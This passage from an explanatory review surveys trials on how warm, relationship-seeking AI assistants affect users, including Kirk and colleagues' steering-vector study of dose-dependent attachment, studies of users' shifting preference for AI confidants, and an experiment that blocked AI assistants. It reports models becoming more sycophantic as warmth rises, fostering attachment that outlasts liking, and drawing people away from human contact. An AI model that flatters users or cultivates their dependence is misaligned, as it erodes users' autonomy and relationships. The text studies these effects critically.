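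Other users seem less able to do without Claude. Some told it that they couldn't think for themselves, asked whether they should shower or eat first, or worried about reaching their message limit. These users may have struggled with decisions long before they used Claude, and it may be helping them cope. Or they may have lost the habit of deciding because Claude was always available. One conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a user might give a thumbs-up in either case.

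Sharma and colleagues propose interviewing users and following them across many conversations. This could identify people who later regret deferring so much. It would be harder to identify people whose values had changed, because their judgements and actions would match their new values, so nothing would be wrong by the audit's definition. To detect the change, researchers would need to know what these people valued before they started using the assistant.

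## Month-long trials of AI conversation partners

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues questioned 2,028 British adults before, during and after four weeks of talking to an AI every weekday. The researchers controlled how warm and personal the AI was, and tracked participants' mood, approval, attachment and wishes for the future separately.

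### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from something, from *wanting*, the urge to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, as when someone who enjoys a café wants to go back, but a gambler can feel driven to play a machine that has stopped being much fun. Parfit's original drug is an extreme case, because Ruth craves every injection and gets no pleasure from it. If wanting and liking are separate, her wanting the injection while she has it doesn't make it pleasant, which weakens Heathwood's objection to the case.

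Ratings mostly reflect liking, while return visits and requests for more may reflect wanting. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished.

### Setting the dose

The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. Such a model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a *steering vector*, on about 16,000 examples that contrasted a warm, personal reply with a cool, formal one. Adding the vector to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool replies more likely.

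The dose, written λ, is the multiple of the vector that the researchers add. At λ = 1 the model jokes, professes feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows interest in the user as a friend would. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. Each participant got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. The researchers call the positive doses relationship-seeking and the negative ones relationship-avoiding.

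Written instructions could have produced similar styles, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this partway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model, at doses of ±1.5, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore couldn't adjust the AI's manner, although they could with most real assistants.

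The vector that changed the model's warmth also raised its score on a sycophancy test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be effects of flattery.

Half of the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest debated British policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers paid everyone for their time, so attendance can't measure engagement.

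### The signals side by side

The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models with people who used relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations.

| Signal | When people reported it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | after each conversation | +7.4 |
| Likeability | after each conversation | +5.4 |
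| Mood | before and after each emotional conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness at parting | weekly | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | weekly | +10.3 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | before and after the month | +5.8 |
| Helpfulness | after each conversation | no clear difference (+0.2) |
| Emotional health | before and after the month | no clear difference (0.00) |
| Social health | before and after the month | no clear difference (+0.04) |

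A company that tracked only the first six signals would conclude that the warmer models were better for people. Emotional health combines answers about depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health covers loneliness and contact with friends and family. The estimate for emotional health has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the trial could have detected an effect as large as the 0.06 that people gained by leaving Facebook. But the estimate compares one kind of AI with another, so a month of conversation with either kind could still have helped or harmed people.

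The warmer models also changed what people believed about AI. Their users rated the AI 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and were 4.9 points more inclined to think AI systems really are conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief about consciousness a month later.

### Twenty conversations later

After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session as their novelty wore off, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. If both trends had continued at these rates, the gap would have closed after about six weeks.

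Sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. A participant whose attachment hadn't changed since the first Friday might still have felt sadder on the last one. The comparison between warm and cold models is more reliable, because the conversations were ending for both groups.

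People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer models. In a deepening friendship, understanding grows even as the excitement fades.

The measures diverged even more clearly by conversation topic. At first, people who discussed emotional matters found the AI more likeable and engaging than people who debated policy did. Averaged over the month, they found it no more engaging and rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Yet they scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which covers acting on the AI's advice and wishing they could consult it between sessions. This gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. They also wanted future AI companionship more, by 7.5 points, and their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations.

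That last result may mean that people who discussed their feelings missed a benefit. People who debated policy for a month ended up with better emotional health than people who had a single session, while those who discussed their feelings for a month ended up about the same as the single-session group. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

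A company that tested the warm models in a single session would have overestimated how appealing people would find them a month later and missed most of the attachment. Ratings of engagement and likeability agreed in that first session, and only repeated measurement showed that liking faded while sadness at parting grew. Asking how helpful the models were would have given a useful warning from the start, because people never found the warm models more helpful, even on the first day.

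Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found the AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. People's sense of how competent, useful and close the AI was depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them.

### Saying goodbye

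People may misreport their own attachment, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness at parting than the others (65.6 against 35.9).

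The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. Many people evidently say goodbye out of politeness, even to an AI they have just met. Relationship-seeking models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because the coldest model also got many. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. The behavioural test supports the finding that attachment grows with exposure more strongly than the finding that warmth increases attachment.

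### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and sadness at parting rose or fell over the month, and used the results to sort people into four profiles.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness at parting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. They express how much the AI's behaviour added to this group as the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed to a risk to produce one extra case. It was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 11 for the two together compared with neither. The published odds imply that relationship-seeking models alone raised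 the share of people in this group from about 21% to 25%, and that relationship-seeking models with emotional conversations raised it from about 18% to 27%.

"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, because the profile depends only on whether two lines slope up or down. A tiny change counts as much as a large one, and the trial didn't show that people with this profile became less healthy. The final week's rise in sadness would also have moved many people into the top row.

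Liking and wanting still tended to move together. Sadness rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two changes had been unrelated, 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have wanted the AI more while liking it less, but only 23% did. So although liking and wanting diverged on average over the month, people who came to like the AI more were still more likely than others to miss it more. A company that looked only at whether the two agreed within individuals would find some agreement, and might not notice that warm models were increasing the number of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less.

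### The most appealing dose

Researchers chose the doses in this trial, and no training process rewarded the model for making anyone attached, so the results can't show that an optimizer would learn to produce attachment the way Williams's assistants learned to encourage gambling. They do show the effects an optimizer would encounter if it adjusted warmth to please users.

Engagement peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and fell at λ = 1, where the AI's professions of feeling and claims of lived experience seem to have put people off. Attachment, the wish for future companionship and the perception of the AI as a friend also peaked at λ = 0.5. A company could therefore maximise attachment unintentionally by choosing the version that users found most engaging.

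Assistants were already close to that point. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by almost one point a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28. A general effort to make assistants pleasant would have the same result, so these scores don't show that companies had optimized for attachment.

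Longer tests would help, but two weeks may be too short. At the rates in this trial, the warm models would still lead in engagement by nearly 8 points after two weeks of weekday conversations, and many platforms would have decided whether to launch by then.

### A growing preference for AI

The wish for AI companionship is a preference for using more AI. In one trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT also asked whether people would rather confide in an AI or in another person. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

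Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on the trial's main outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group, but this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

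Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, later analysed another question from the same trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues", and could pick more than one option. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
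|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics serves as a baseline, and its preferences hardly moved, so daily ChatGPT use alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift didn't require much emotional conversation either. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and under 10% in the open-ended group, but the preference for AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) adds that nobody had told the AI to act as an emotional supporter and that people weren't using a companion app.

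Before any conversations, however, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If each group had about 330 people, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. Dropout may explain the gap, since the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group, those who remained may have been readier to change their minds. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but that can't correct for a difference in how ready people were to change them.

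It's also unclear whether people came to want something different or learned that the AI was useful. Someone who finds that ChatGPT gives sensible advice about a difficult sister might reasonably choose it next time. Stated preferences shifted most among people whose AI often validated their feelings or expressed affection or empathy. That could be useful support, or the kind of flattery that people rated highly in single-session experiments. The trial recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they later confided in.

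### Support that people had and hadn't chosen

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of a single conversation in two further experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. Each person recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which, and let them talk for five minutes.

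People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than any group that talked to a stranger. People who wanted a stranger but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to strangers, but generally rated the conversation no better on other measures. Another language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference probably came from what people had wanted. Earlier findings that AI support beat human support may therefore have depended on who chose to take part.

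Afterwards, the researchers asked people which partner they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. This pattern held regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, and warn that it could gradually lead people away from one another, because an AI is always available.

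The published group sizes suggest a more hopeful reading, that most of the difference came from people becoming more willing to talk to strangers after trying it. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to the AI had preferred an AI, and that share hardly changed. Among those who went on to talk to a stranger, the share fell from 62.2% to 45.5% after five minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because the first question was about the experience people had just recalled and the second was about their next one. People also found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, which someone who always turns to an AI wouldn't discover.

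### Two weeks without AI

These trials all gave people an AI to talk to. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, for either two weeks or a single day.

People who went two weeks without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but spent about as much time working. Their emotional state and general well-being didn't detectably change. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, those who had taken the longer break were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

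Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. An assistant can therefore reduce people's contact with others just by answering well, without flattering anyone or encouraging attachment. Its thumbs-ups, return visits and helpfulness ratings would all look good, and each would accurately reflect how well it did the task.

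Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to help them. In the later survey, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did, but usage records from the people who shared them showed no clear difference. If people overstated how much their habits had changed, they may also have overstated the change in their loneliness.

### Trials that found a benefit or no effect

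Some AI programmes do seem to help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomized trial conducted during a semester. People who used the AI reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the AI.

In Kirk's trial, by contrast, the improvement in mood from relationship-seeking models shrank from session to session. The two AIs had different purposes, and Kirk and colleagues say their results apply to general assistants that people use for emotional support, not to AI trained for therapy. A benefit that grows over weeks and extends to loneliness is better evidence than a high rating after one conversation.

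*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular AI companion, with people who played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial lasted 21 days and had 183 participants, and chatting had no overall effect on loniness, social health or relationships. A trial of that size could easily miss effects as small as those in the larger studies. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which shows that harmless activities can also be habit-forming.

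None of these trials lasted much longer than six weeks, and people can use an assistant for years. Longer studies have had to observe people who chose how much to use AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes one that followed adults in four countries for a year. Lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But a bereavement or a move to a new city could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot, so these studies can't show how much of the loneliness the chatbot caused.
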